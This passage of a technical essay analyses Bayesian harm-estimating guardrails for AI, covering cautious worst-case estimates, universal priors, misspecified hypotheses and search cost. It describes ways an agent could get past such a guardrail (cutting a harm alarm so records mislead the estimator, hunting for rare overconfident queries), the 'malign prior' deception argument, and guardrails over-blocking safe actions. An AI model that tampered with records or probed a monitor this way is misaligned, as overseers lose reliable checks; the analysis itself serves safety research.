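The last column shows why the cautious estimate would rule out almost any action. Suppose one theory has nearly all the posterior. For any action A that nobody has yet tried, another program copies this theory but adds the exception that A leads to disaster. If the exception takes 100 bits to write, the new theory starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the prior mass of the original. Both predict the same observations until someone tries A, so the ratio between them stays the same. The new theory's posterior is then about 8 × 10⁻³¹, far above the cutoff of 5 × 10⁻⁹³, so it is in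 the set. It gives A a harm probability of 1, so the cautious estimate rules out A whatever the threshold.

A good safety record doesn't solve this. If an action has been harmless 10,000 times, a program can still predict disaster on attempt 10,001. Specifying that number adds only about 14 bits to the program, plus a little more to mark where the number ends. If that attempt is safe, a program that predicts disaster on attempt 10,002 is still in the set.

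Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since simple theories may wrongly treat harmless actions as harmful even when they fit an arbitrarily large dataset. In their small bandit experiment, the program rejected almost all actions when α was close to 0. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. This might make the agent more useful, but a theory that predicts disaster only in the future fits past demonstrations as well as it fits any other data.

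One could choose a larger α and accept a weaker guarantee. With α = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01, the guarantee covers only true theories with a prior mass above 10⁻⁴, which are at most 13 bits long. Hardly any theory of a pump, let alone of an AI system, is that short. Exceptions of up to 19 bits would still remain in the set.

Theories that describe only part of the world might help. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. If 40 bits were enough to describe the relevant danger, α could be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. Kusum's result on partial rules, described earlier, shows that a bound on prediction error can depend on the length of a rule instead of a whole theory of the world. No such theorem exists yet for harm, and false warnings of 46 bits or fewer would still pass.

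### What more data can repair

The limit of δ times the prior is a worst case, and data often raise the true theory's posterior far above it. With independent observations, a rival's log odds against the true theory fall with each observation, on average by the relative entropy between the true distribution and the rival's. If a rival starts with 2³⁰⁰ times the prior mass of the true theory and loses 0.01 bits per observation, the true theory overtakes it after about 300/0.01 = 30,000 observations. A rival that puts the probability of a high reading at 56% when it is really 50% loses about this much, and random variation typically makes the true theory overtake it about 3,000 observations earlier or later.

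A prior of 2⁻³⁰⁰ is no great obstacle when there is plenty of data and the theories make different predictions about it. A designer could let the system observe for a long time and then treat the posterior as a new prior. If the true theory had reached a posterior of one half by then, α could be just under 0.005, and the plausible set would hold at most about 140 theories. But the designer couldn't verify that the true theory had reached one half, because nobody knows which theory is true.

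Data about accidents are more harmful to collect. In an earlier example, accidents happened once in a thousand steps, but their probability under one theory was one in a million. That theory loses about 0.0085 bits per step to the true theory, so if it starts with a 300-bit advantage, the true theory needs about 35,000 steps to overtake it. About 35 accidents will have happened by then. The system can't learn this way if even one accident is intolerable.

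Some rival theories never lose probability relative to the true theory. Suppose the true theory is that an action nobody has tried would destroy the plant, and a theory 300 bits shorter predicts the same observations but implies that the action is safe. The relative entropy between them is zero on the data collected so far, so after a million observations the odds are still 2³⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the shorter theory. An estimator that averages over both will put the risk at about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹.

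This is also the main difficulty for the cautious estimate. To include a true warning that takes 300 extra bits to describe, the plausible set has to include false warnings of the same length, because no data collected so far can distinguish them. Only evidence that bears on the untried action could distinguish them, such as a test on a spare pump or a measurement of the casing.

### Harm and recorded harm

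Data can also favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in how they define the variable that stands for harm. In the true theory, the variable is 1 when harm has occurred, while in its rival it is 1 when the records show that harm has occurred. As long as the recording works, the two theories make the same predictions, and the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

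Suppose the recording then fails, perhaps because someone has cut the wire to the pump's burst alarm, and the pump bursts but the log shows no burst. The estimator learns from the log, so this entry counts as evidence for the theory about records. If the theory about harm gave such an entry a probability of one in a thousand and the theory about records gave it a probability close to one, a single false entry would shift the odds by a factor of about a thousand in the wrong direction. An agent that wanted to get past the guardrail would have a reason to cause such failures.

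The plausible set partly solves this problem. Bengio and colleagues show that, until the recording fails, both theories stay in the set with a probability that approaches 1 as α shrinks. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the program can block the first attempt. The guarantee ends once an attempt succeeds, and it depends on a small α, which also causes the overcaution.

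### Universal priors that mislead an agent

The choice of universal machine affects a predictor only by a constant, but it can have a much larger effect on a system that chooses actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior over computable environments and takes the actions that maximise its expected future reward.

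Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior from any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The prior puts about 99% of its weight on a "hell" environment, which behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The other 1% goes to the ordinary mixture. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment has positive weight.

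While the agent follows the policy, both parts predict the same observations, so the weights stay at 99% and 1%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from deviating. It will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.01, even if another action would yield 1. For example, in a task of guessing bits, the agent would stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing does better.

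The agent predicts well throughout. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns the true value of the policy it follows but may never learn what other actions would lead to. Programs for the ordinary machine need only about 7 extra bits on the machine behind this dogmatic prior. That change of machine would raise a predictor's loss bound by about 7 bits, but it can determine everything the agent does.

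They also describe an indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about the first m steps. Each program on the prior's machine begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over all scramblings, every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of outcomes, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action. A harm estimator with this prior would give every action the same risk during those m steps, whatever it had observed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third example, a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, from taking any action.

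A defender can reply that nobody would choose such machines by accident. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. One could require that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but then the choice of reference machine needs the same justification. They cite Markus Müller's attempt to derive natural machines from how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

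Exploration is the other standard remedy. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, discussed earlier with the grain-of-truth problem, in which an agent acts on sampled hypotheses. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses. To do this, it must take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this criterion by entering a trap, where no action does much good and the best available one is easy to find.

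A guardrail has the same problem as AIXI, because it gets no direct evidence about the actions it blocks. A strong false warning in the prior makes the guardrail block the action, so the warning persists. If the prior is falsely reassuring, the guardrail allows the action, and an accident provides the evidence that the prior was wrong.

### Hypotheses that predict well in order to mislead

Leike and Hutter's bad priors require an unlucky or hostile choice of machine, but Paul Christiano has argued that even an ordinary universal prior may favour manipulative hypotheses. Mark Xu sets out a version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

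The argument starts from the fact that a description-length prior does not depend on how long a program runs. To predict what a person will type next, a program could simulate the person, the Earth or the whole universe. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. A whole universe may have a shorter description than one planet, since its laws and starting conditions may be simple.

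Some short programs may therefore contain intelligent beings. These beings could work out that their universe has a short description, and that someone elsewhere might be using a universal prior to make decisions. If they wanted to influence those decisions, they could make their universe output correct predictions for a long time, which would raise the program's posterior probability, and then output a false one at an important moment. In a harm estimator, the false prediction could be that a single harmful action is safe.

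Xu makes rough estimates of the program lengths involved. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules and can produce complex patterns. He guesses that its rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a procedure for reading the output might take about 16 bytes, within a range of 10 to 1,000. He estimates that picking out one important decision by one user of the prior takes a million bytes or more. Any program that predicts this user's data has to supply that information, so 1,000 bytes for a universe with inhabitants would add little to its length. These figures are guesses, and the argument depends on differences between lengths that nobody can calculate.

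One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to making false predictions must be longer than one that never switches. Xu replies that the program wouldn't need to contain the switch, because the false predictions would come from the plans of beings that evolve inside it. Another objection is that these beings would struggle to control the part of their universe that the program reads out. He answers that they could send the same message through many likely channels, and that the reading procedure only has to be simple compared with those of other programs that predict equally well. He accepts that simulating other universes might take more resources than the influence is worth to the beings, and treats this as an empirical question.

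*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that beings inside a computer program can't, strictly speaking, use the universal prior or simulate anyone who does, because it isn't computable. This weakens the argument that the ideal prior is malign, but it is less reassuring about real systems, which could only use computable approximations that the beings might be able to simulate.

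*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who now considers the argument not obviously flawed. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so an ordinary theory has to use bits to locate a sensor on an inhabited planet, when the observations might have come from inside a star. A theory in which the beings produce the data needs fewer bits for this, because they would target only decision-makers. But the post also lists many obstacles. For example, life has to evolve early in a very simple universe, and its descendants must care about other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. The beings' hypothesis would also lose probability each time an important moment passed without interference. The post tentatively concludes that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

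In the comments on that post, a defender of universal induction proposes considering only programs below a certain length and running time, and notes that the bound on total error still holds. Another commenter replies that a manipulative program can stay well within such a bound if it makes false predictions rarely and at carefully chosen times. The reply is correct about the bound, since the catastrophe in the earlier example added only 100 bits of loss. Another objection in the exchange is that a time limit would probably also exclude a full simulation of our own universe. The defender answers that scientific theories usually rely on approximations that take less computation.

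The argument for manipulative beings remains speculative, but any hypothesis with a perfect record can be wrong about the next action, even if nothing inside it intends to deceive. The resulting harm depends on how the estimator combines its hypotheses. Suppose a misleading hypothesis has a posterior of 99.9% and assigns an action zero risk of harm, while the true theory has the remaining 0.1% and puts the risk at 50%. An estimator that averages them gives a risk of 0.05% and allows the action. An estimator that takes the worst case over the plausible set gives at least 50% if the true theory is in the set. Under that condition, a misleading hypothesis can't make the estimator allow a dangerous action, though it can still make it block a safe one.

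## Arguments about language: can sentences and code state every theory?

Every harm bound in the previous section needs the true theory to have some prior mass. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues try to ensure this with a hypothesis space of programs and sentences, arguing that language and code are general enough to express a correct theory of the world. Even if they are, something still has to propose that theory, and a harm estimator has to work out what each theory implies about the data.

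### Statements and causal models

The basic unit of the design is the statement-variable, a yes-or-no variable that is named by a sentence and equals 1 if the sentence is true. The sentence must be capable of being true or false, as "The casing of pump 7 has a crack" is. "Hello!" does not qualify, but a sentence reporting that someone said "Hello!" does.

Most text enters the training data only as a record that somebody claimed something. If an inspector wrote that the casing is sound, the data show only that the inspector wrote it. Whether the casing is sound is a separate variable, which the system must consider as a possible explanation of what the inspector wrote.

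A hypothesis about the world is a causal model, which is a program. Given any statement-variable, the program returns the variables that cause it and a rule for computing its value from those causes and random noise. For "pump 7 bursts at noon", it might return "the casing has a crack" and "the pressure rises before noon", with a rule that produces a burst half the time when both are true. The prior gives every causal model positive probability, and the paper suggests a prior that favours models with short descriptions.

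A causal model is correct if conditioning the prior on it gives the true probabilities. Requirement 3.11 is that at least one correct model exists, which is the realizability assumption again. The argument for it in Remark 3.12 is that models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, so every known scientific model should be expressible. This argument also relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can carry out any procedure a person could carry out by following fixed rules.

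This is a good argument about known science. A theory that yields numerical predictions does so through a procedure that a computer can run. A cracked casing is also easy to describe, so this hypothesis space improves on the pump program with two hypotheses. But the Church–Turing thesis is about procedures, and it doesn't establish that the world follows one. Even setting aside the non-computable and self-referential worlds discussed earlier, we could express every known model and still have none that is exactly true.

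A good program is also not enough to meet the definition of a correct model. The true probabilities cover both the facts and which of them get recorded, but a causal model has no equations for the recording, so the prior has to describe it correctly. Suppose the operators read the gauge only on quiet days, but under every causal model the prior treats the readings as taken at random. Then no model meets the definition, even if it describes the pump perfectly.

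The paper also requires that the mechanism behind any future event be identical to one that has already operated, and justifies this by the constancy of causal laws. This is reasonable for cracks in metal, which have caused many failures. A new kind of AI system will obey the same laws of physics as earlier systems, but it is less clear that any past event followed the same mechanism at the level of description a practical model would use.

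### Generalisation as optimisation

P* denotes the true probabilities, Pₙ the exact posterior after n records, and Q the trained network that approximates Pₙ. The usual problem of generalisation is that a network trained on examples can fail on questions unlike those examples. Here, the prior and the data determine Pₙ, which gives the target answer to every question, including questions about the future. More computation can bring Q closer to Pₙ without new data. Bengio and colleagues therefore claim that generalisation becomes an optimisation problem, that of minimising a training loss that is zero only when Q equals Pₙ.

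The error that matters for safety has a second part:

|P* − Q| ≤ |P* − Pₙ| + |Pₙ − Q|

Optimisation reduces only the last term. Suppose the casing is cracked, but all the data come from the gauge, and the probability of a crack under Pₙ is 0.2%. If the chance of a burst is 50% with a crack and 0.1% without one, the risk of a burst under Pₙ is about 0.2%. A perfectly trained network will output the same 0.2%, although the real risk is 50%.

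Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Their safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors combine to bring about some harm. This danger is also measured using Pₙ. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm under Pₙ by more than a set amount compared with making no predictions. The network that outputs 0.2% matches Pₙ, so it could pass this test.

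The argument also depends on Pₙ itself being safe behind the guardrail, which the paper assumes but does not prove. The guardrail checks predictions one at a time, so risks that are acceptable individually can accumulate. If each of a hundred predictions multiplies the odds of harm by 1.01, the odds end up about 2.7 times as high.

Optimisation can also leave Q inaccurate on some questions. The paper assumes that Q approaches Pₙ on all but a shrinking share of the questions that arise in deployment. Q may still be overconfident on rare questions, much as an established scientific theory can fail when an experiment tests it under new conditions. An agent trying to get past the guardrail would look for such questions, and the paper excludes adversarial queries from its scope.

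### A sentence has no likelihood of its own

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis. A program that defines a probability distribution provides this, at least in principle. A sentence usually doesn't, so it needs a scorer, a component that estimates how probable the data would be if the sentence were true.

Suppose the only two hypotheses are "this compound is toxic at high doses" and "this compound is harmless at any dose", each with a prior probability of one half. Each rat has a 1% chance of dying from other causes, whatever the dose. Ten rats receive 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, and all survive. One scorer takes "high" to mean 50 mg/kg or more and expects a toxic compound to kill 30% of rats at 50 mg/kg. Another takes it to mean more than 500 mg/kg, and so expects only the background deaths at 50 mg/kg. Both expect a toxic compound to kill 80% of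 rats at 1,000 mg/kg.

| What the scorer takes "high" to mean | Likelihood of no deaths | Posterior of "toxic at high doses" | Estimated risk of death at 1,000 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg/kg or more | 0.028 | 3% | 3.4% |
| More than 500 mg/kg | 0.904 | 50% | 40% |

With a threshold of 5%, an estimator using the first scorer would allow the larger dose, and one using the second would block it. If the compound is toxic only above 500 mg/kg, the first scorer rejected a true sentence that started with half the prior mass. More data of the same kind would make this worse. If a hundred rats survived at 50 mg/kg, the first scorer would put the odds against the true sentence at about 10¹⁵ to 1.

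Each hypothesis is therefore a sentence paired with a scorer. A hypothesis space that contains every sentence can still be misspecified if its scorer gives the true sentence the wrong likelihood. Putting prior mass on the true sentence does not help, because the pair of that sentence and a correct scorer still has no prior mass.

One remedy is to write more precise sentences. "Above 500 mg/kg it kills 80% of rats, and below that dose it kills none" leaves the scorer much less to interpret. But more precise sentences take more bits, so a description-length prior gives each one less mass, and there are many more of them to search. A sentence precise enough to determine every likelihood is in effect a program.

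The other remedy is to keep several interpretations open. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to have "semantic coverage", meaning it doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading of a sentence unless the data warrant it. Splitting the prior mass on "toxic at high doses" equally between the two readings gives a posterior of about 34% after ten surviving rats and an estimated risk of about 28% at 1,000 mg/kg, so the estimator blocks the dose. This works because one of the two readings is correct. If the compound is toxic only after weeks of daily doses, neither reading is correct.

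They expect the predictor to learn the correct meanings of statements during training. A statement about the world has to fit measurements, translations, paraphrases, contradictions and the claims of many different speakers. A predictor that gave the statement a hidden meaning would need extra description length to fit all of these, so the prior would assign it a lower probability. They call this semantic anchoring.

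Anchoring should work well for common words with many observable consequences, but less well where two readings agree on everything observed so far and differ only about an untried action. Consistency checks may not help either, because the first scorer in the toxicity example breaks no rule of probability. In the LawZero design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements, but the predictor judges whether they are true, so a consistent misreading affects both the explanation and the final estimate. Bengio and colleagues treat adequate semantics as an assumption that developers need to test, and suggest checking, for example, whether the answer stays the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question.

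### Letting a language model write the hypotheses

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, gives a concrete version in which the scorer doesn't have to interpret vague sentences. A user describes a problem in plain words. A language model then acts as the proposer, writing many candidate programs in Stan, a programming language for statistical models. Statistical software runs each program on the data. Given a text t and data x, the posterior of a program m is

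P(m | x, t) ∝ P(m | t) · P(x | m)

The first factor is the probability that the language model generates program m, so the language model serves as the prior. The second is the probability that the program assigns to the data. Because the system samples programs from the language model, those with a higher prior already appear more often in the sample, so the system weights each sampled program by the second factor alone. The final prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

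In one test, the user had recorded rain on 8 of 22 days and wanted a forecast for the next day. Domke sampled 1,024 programs from the language model Llama-3.3-70B, and 960 of them ran. Many treated the days as independent and gave rain a probability near 36%. Others accounted for the tendency of consecutive days to be alike and, since it had rained on the last few days, gave about 67%. An equal-weight average gave 57%, but the Bayesian average gave 79%, because one program that modelled dependence over several days received most of the posterior weight.

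The same thing happened in other tests. On a problem about opinion polls, one program out of 568 received essentially all the weight, and the result was not obviously better than a plain average. On a harder problem about the density of gold along a rod, only 71 of 16,384 programs ran on the larger dataset. One of them received almost all the weight, and this time the result was clearly better than a plain average.

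When one program in a sample has nearly all the weight, a larger sample might contain a better program that would change the answer. Domke's error analysis supports this concern. Suppose one program should have almost all the posterior weight, but the language model writes it only once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 1,024 programs would miss it about 90% of the time. The weights of the sampled programs would still add up to one, so nothing in the output would show that it was missing. Domke warns that the language model must not give vanishingly small probability to programs that fit the data especially well.

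Even when hypotheses are programs, their scores can be wrong. The exact probability of the data is usually too hard to compute, so the system uses a lower bound. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) shows that this bound depends on how the language model writes the program. The main example is a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools. One version of the program draws each school's effect directly from a bell curve with an unknown mean and width. The other draws a number from a standard bell curve, then scales and shifts it. The two versions are mathematically the same hypothesis, but with Domke's inference method their weights differed by a factor of up to 1.9. In a similar problem with 64 groups, the factor was up to 8.9.

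A factor of 8.9 is about three bits, which is small beside the differences of hundreds of bits discussed earlier. Plenty of data would usually outweigh it, but it matters when two hypotheses are close. Xu found that neither way of writing the program is always better, so a designer can't correct the error by choosing a standard form. Each language model also had stable tendencies. Across 360 programs from six models, the share written in the first form ranged from 0% to 100%. He proposes generating alternative versions of each program, verifying that they are equivalent, and using the tightest bound.

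A more basic limitation is that averaging by posterior weight assumes a good program is in the sample. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out that Domke's method inherits this assumption, and replaces the posterior weights with stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as accurate as possible, whether or not any single program is true. In the fair-coin example, with two hypotheses that put heads at 75% and 25%, Bayes' rule keeps swinging between the two, while stacking would settle on roughly equal weights and correctly forecast about 50%.

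Stacking can do this because it checks forecasts against observed outcomes. It would not help with the cracked pump casing, because "Seal sound" already predicts the gauge correctly. Stacking would give that hypothesis nearly all the weight, and the estimated risk of a burst would stay close to 0.1%.

### Theories that nobody has proposed

Someone or something has to propose a theory before a scorer can judge it. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe refrigerants. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from these gases was destroying the ozone layer. A chemist in 1930 already had the words to state that hypothesis, so language was not the obstacle.

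In a 2024 essay, Bengio gives a partial answer. He argues that known theories would have very short descriptions, because a hypothesis could cite the article that contains the theory. Citing one of 100 million articles takes about 27 bits, while writing out the theory might take thousands. This supports his suggestion that a system that reads the literature would miss only theories that people also miss. He adds that if someone could use a plausible published theory to predict that an action causes harm, the system would predict it too.

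This is the most practical argument for a hypothesis space built on language. The freedom to choose a reference machine looked like a weakness of Solomonoff's prior, but here it is used to build in what people already know. Such a hypothesis space would also cover many ordinary accidents, whose causes are well understood in general. But citing an article doesn't supply a likelihood, so the scorer still has to work out what the theory implies for a particular pump. The system also has to identify the theory as relevant. And every new theory starts with a lower prior because it has to be described in full.

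Philosophers of science discussed the problem of missing theories long before anyone proposed this design. In *Scientific Inference* (1970), Abner Shimony suggested reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the theories proposed so far is true. But the catch-all makes no definite predictions. Suppose the pump program gives it a prior probability of 5% and reduces the probabilities of the other two hypotheses in proportion. After two low readings, the catch-all's posterior probability could be anywhere from 0% to 42%, depending on how likely low readings are if it is true. The probability of a burst under the catch-all is also unknown, so the estimated risk could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

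In theory, a universal prior solves this problem. The catch-all then consists of the programs that nobody has examined, and its likelihood is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by prior mass. But nobody can compute that average without running the programs, so a working system still faces Shimony's difficulty for everything outside its effective prior (the part of the prior that its search reaches).

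When somebody proposes a new theory, the natural step is to take its prior mass from the catch-all. John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), observes that as this repeats, the catch-all shrinks and later theories start with less. If the catch-all begins at 5% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth theory starts at 0.005%. Earman worries that a good theory that arrives late may have little chance of winning. But a computer can work with a prior that small if the data distinguish the new theory from the old ones.

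Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, offer a more systematic treatment that describes the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, a second rule, used alongside Bayes' rule, splits the catch-all into the new theory and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the ratios between the old theories' probabilities unchanged. Evidence that was already available can then support the new theory. For a harm estimator, this would be a principled way to add a cracked casing after an inspector suggests it, but it gives no way to calculate the risk from cracks before anyone has suggested them.

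In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. If he is right, the theories that humans also miss have often included the one that science later adopted, so Bengio's reassurance is weaker than it seems.

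One reply to Stanford, from Ludwig Fahrbach's *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011), is that most scientific work is recent, so nineteenth-century failures are weak evidence about theories that have survived modern testing. Stanford has answered that peer review and large-scale funding may make modern science more conservative about new ideas. Another reply, more important for harm estimation, is that a superseded theory can still give good answers to practical questions, as Newton's mechanics does for bridges, so a harm estimator may not need the true fundamental theory. But it does need the theories that bear on the harm, and people can miss one of those for decades, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons. An AI system might think of hypotheses that people would not, but a library of existing articles wouldn't be what made this possible.

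### Theories of only part of the world

A designer could also stop requiring a complete true theory. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues suggested bounds based on partial explanations, which might remove the need to give prior mass to a single model that is correct about everything.

Vanessa Kosoy has developed mathematics for this. She defines an incomplete model as a set of probability distributions that all satisfy some condition, such as the earlier rule about the chance of a burst after two low readings. The model is true if the real distribution is in the set. In *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017), Kosoy shows how to forecast from a countable list of such models so that, whenever one of them is true, the forecasts converge to its set. As in Kusum's theorem on partial rules, this holds however complicated the rest of the world is.

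Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, extends the idea to decisions. An agent judges each policy by its worst expected result across the distributions in its set, and chooses the policy for which that result is best. If the agent only updated each distribution by Bayes' rule, its later choices could conflict with the plan that looked best at the start. To avoid this, the agent also records how probable each distribution made the observations, and what it would have expected to gain if the observations had been different.

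This replaces realizability with the weaker condition that at least one useful partial model is true and on the list. But the convergence result covers only forecasts of things the system later observes, so it doesn't determine which partial model is right about an action nobody has tried.

Allowing an action also requires more information than blocking it. To block a rise in pressure, the estimator needs only the facts that the pump's casing is cracked and that cracked casings burst at least 30% of the time. To allow the rise, it needs an upper limit on the total risk from every cause. If its partial theory covers seals and casings but places no limit on other failures, some distribution in the set makes a burst certain, and a worst-case rule that blocks risky actions will block the rise.

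## Computational results: the cost of finding a hypothesis with tiny prior mass

A hypothesis space can contain every theory anyone could state, but a harm estimator computes risk from only the few theories its search has found. Simple algebra gives the effect on the estimate when the true theory isn't among them. How often the search misses the true theory depends on how much computation the search requires.

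### A posterior over the hypotheses found

Suppose a search stops after finding a set F of hypotheses, and the system applies Bayes' rule to those alone:

P_F(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) · P(D | h′)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h′ in F. Let P(F) be the total prior mass of F. The effective prior gives each hypothesis in F the mass P(h)/P(F) and gives every other hypothesis zero. To compute its exact posterior, replace P(h) by P(h)/P(F) in the numerator and in every term of the sum. The factor 1/P(F) cancels, which leaves P_F(h | D). The two posteriors are therefore equal whatever the data, and so is every risk estimate computed from them.

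If the search misses the true hypothesis, the system gives the same estimate as a misspecified model that never contained it. Suppose the pump program's hypothesis space includes "casing cracked" with a prior mass of 0.001, and the other two hypotheses share the rest in their old proportions. A crack and a sound seal predict the same gauge readings, so after the 22 readings described earlier, the posterior probability of a crack is still about 0.001. A microphone then picks up a noise that is 1,000 times as probable from a cracked casing as from an intact one. The exact posterior probability of a crack rises to 53%, and the risk of a burst to 26%. If the search never found "casing cracked", the estimated risk of a burst stays near 0.1%, because both remaining hypotheses make the noise equally improbable and that shared factor cancels in Bayes' rule. A designer could still detect the problem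 by checking the denominator, which shows how improbable the noise was, but the gauge readings alone would give no such warning.

Missing a false hypothesis does much less damage than missing the true one. If F contains the truth, leaving out rivals can only shrink the denominator of its posterior, so that posterior is at least as high as in the exact calculation. The truth also stays in the plausible set whenever the exact calculation would have put it there. The cautious harm bound therefore still holds after an incomplete search, even one that chose F after looking at the data, as long as the search found either the true theory or another plausible theory that predicts at least as much harm.

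Claims that a trained model approximates the universal prior can hide what the model leaves out. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) add up the mass of the programs that use a language model to decode a given text, and show that the sum can't exceed Solomonoff's prior for that text. But the same bound holds for any subset of the programs that produce the text. The sum grows as the model predicts better, but the argument doesn't limit the mass of the programs left out of the sum, and it would also work with a much cruder predictor.

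### Drawing from the prior

The simplest search draws hypotheses from the prior and scores each one on the data. A hypothesis with prior mass 2^−K takes an average of 2^K draws to find.

| Length K (bits) | Average number of draws | Time at a billion draws a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 36 years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
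| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ years |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

A computer normally uses 64 bits to store eight characters of English text. A machine a thousand times faster could extend the search by only ten bits in the same time.

More data doesn't reduce the computation needed to find a hypothesis with tiny prior mass. In an earlier example, about 30,000 observations were enough for a 300-bit theory to overtake a rival that started with 2³⁰⁰ times its prior mass. That calculation assumed that somebody already had the theory and could score it. A program that searches by sampling from the prior would almost certainly never draw the theory.

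### Levin search

Searching through programs is also difficult because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Leonid Levin published a solution in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, explains the idea with two algorithms for the same problem. Running both in parallel, each at half speed, takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of length l a fraction 2^−l of the time.

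*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version of Levin search for ordinary computers. The search sets a budget of T steps, runs each program of l bits, up to log₂ T bits, for at most T · 2^−l steps, then doubles T and starts again. With T = 1,024, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes once T reaches 2³⁰, or about a billion. A 60-bit program with the same running time finishes once T reaches 2⁷⁰, which takes at least 37,000 years at a billion steps a second.

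The search takes roughly 2^l times the program's own running time, where l is the program's length in bits. Theorists call the method optimal because, for a given program, the factor 2^l does not grow with the size of the problem. Levin's *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) points out that this notion of optimality ignores constant factors, and infers that people must have efficient guessing methods built in.

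Levin search also needs a fast way to check an answer. The algorithm in Hutter's (2002) *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* avoids both this requirement and the factor 2^l by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast, but it adds a constant that is even larger. A harm estimator can check whether a theory fits the data, but not whether the theory is true, so a Levin search for a theory that fits the gauge readings would stop at "seal sound" before reaching "casing cracked".

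### Importance sampling

A Bayesian estimator averages over the posterior, so it has to weigh many hypotheses instead of stopping at one. Importance sampling estimates this average by drawing hypotheses from an easy-to-sample distribution, called the proposal, and weighting each draw to correct for the difference between the proposal and the posterior. If q(h) is the probability of h under the proposal, the weight is P(h) · P(D | h) / q(h). The estimated risk is the weighted average of the risks under the hypotheses drawn.

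Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the required number of draws is roughly

exp( D(posterior ‖ proposal) )

where D is the relative entropy in natural logarithms. This holds when the logarithm of the weight doesn't vary much across the posterior. Substantially more draws than this are enough, and substantially fewer are not.

If the proposal distribution is the prior and nearly all the posterior is on one K-bit hypothesis, the relative entropy is K bits and the formula again gives 2^K draws. Fewer draws are needed when many hypotheses express the truth. For example, if 1,024 hypotheses of 60 bits each share the posterior equally, the relative entropy is 50 bits, so 2⁵⁰ draws are enough rather than 2⁶⁰.

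With too few draws, the estimate can be wrong and look certain. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a property that has little posterior probability when their condition holds, but whose estimated probability is usually exactly 1 when the sample is too small. If the sample is too small by a factor of 22,000, this happens at least 99.3% of the time.

More precise data can make importance sampling harder. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies the method as observations get less noisy, the prior gets vaguer or the number of unknowns grows. In each case, the posterior moves further from the prior and the method requires more samples.

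Estimating a small probability of harm takes more draws, because the estimate has to be accurate relative to the true probability. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error but is useless as a warning. The sampler therefore has to cover the cases in which harm occurs, and the relevant relative entropy is between the distribution over those cases and the proposal. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the theorem to rare events and notes that the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of draws. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten would take 10,000 times as many draws, although the actual error may fall faster.

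### What a trained proposer changes

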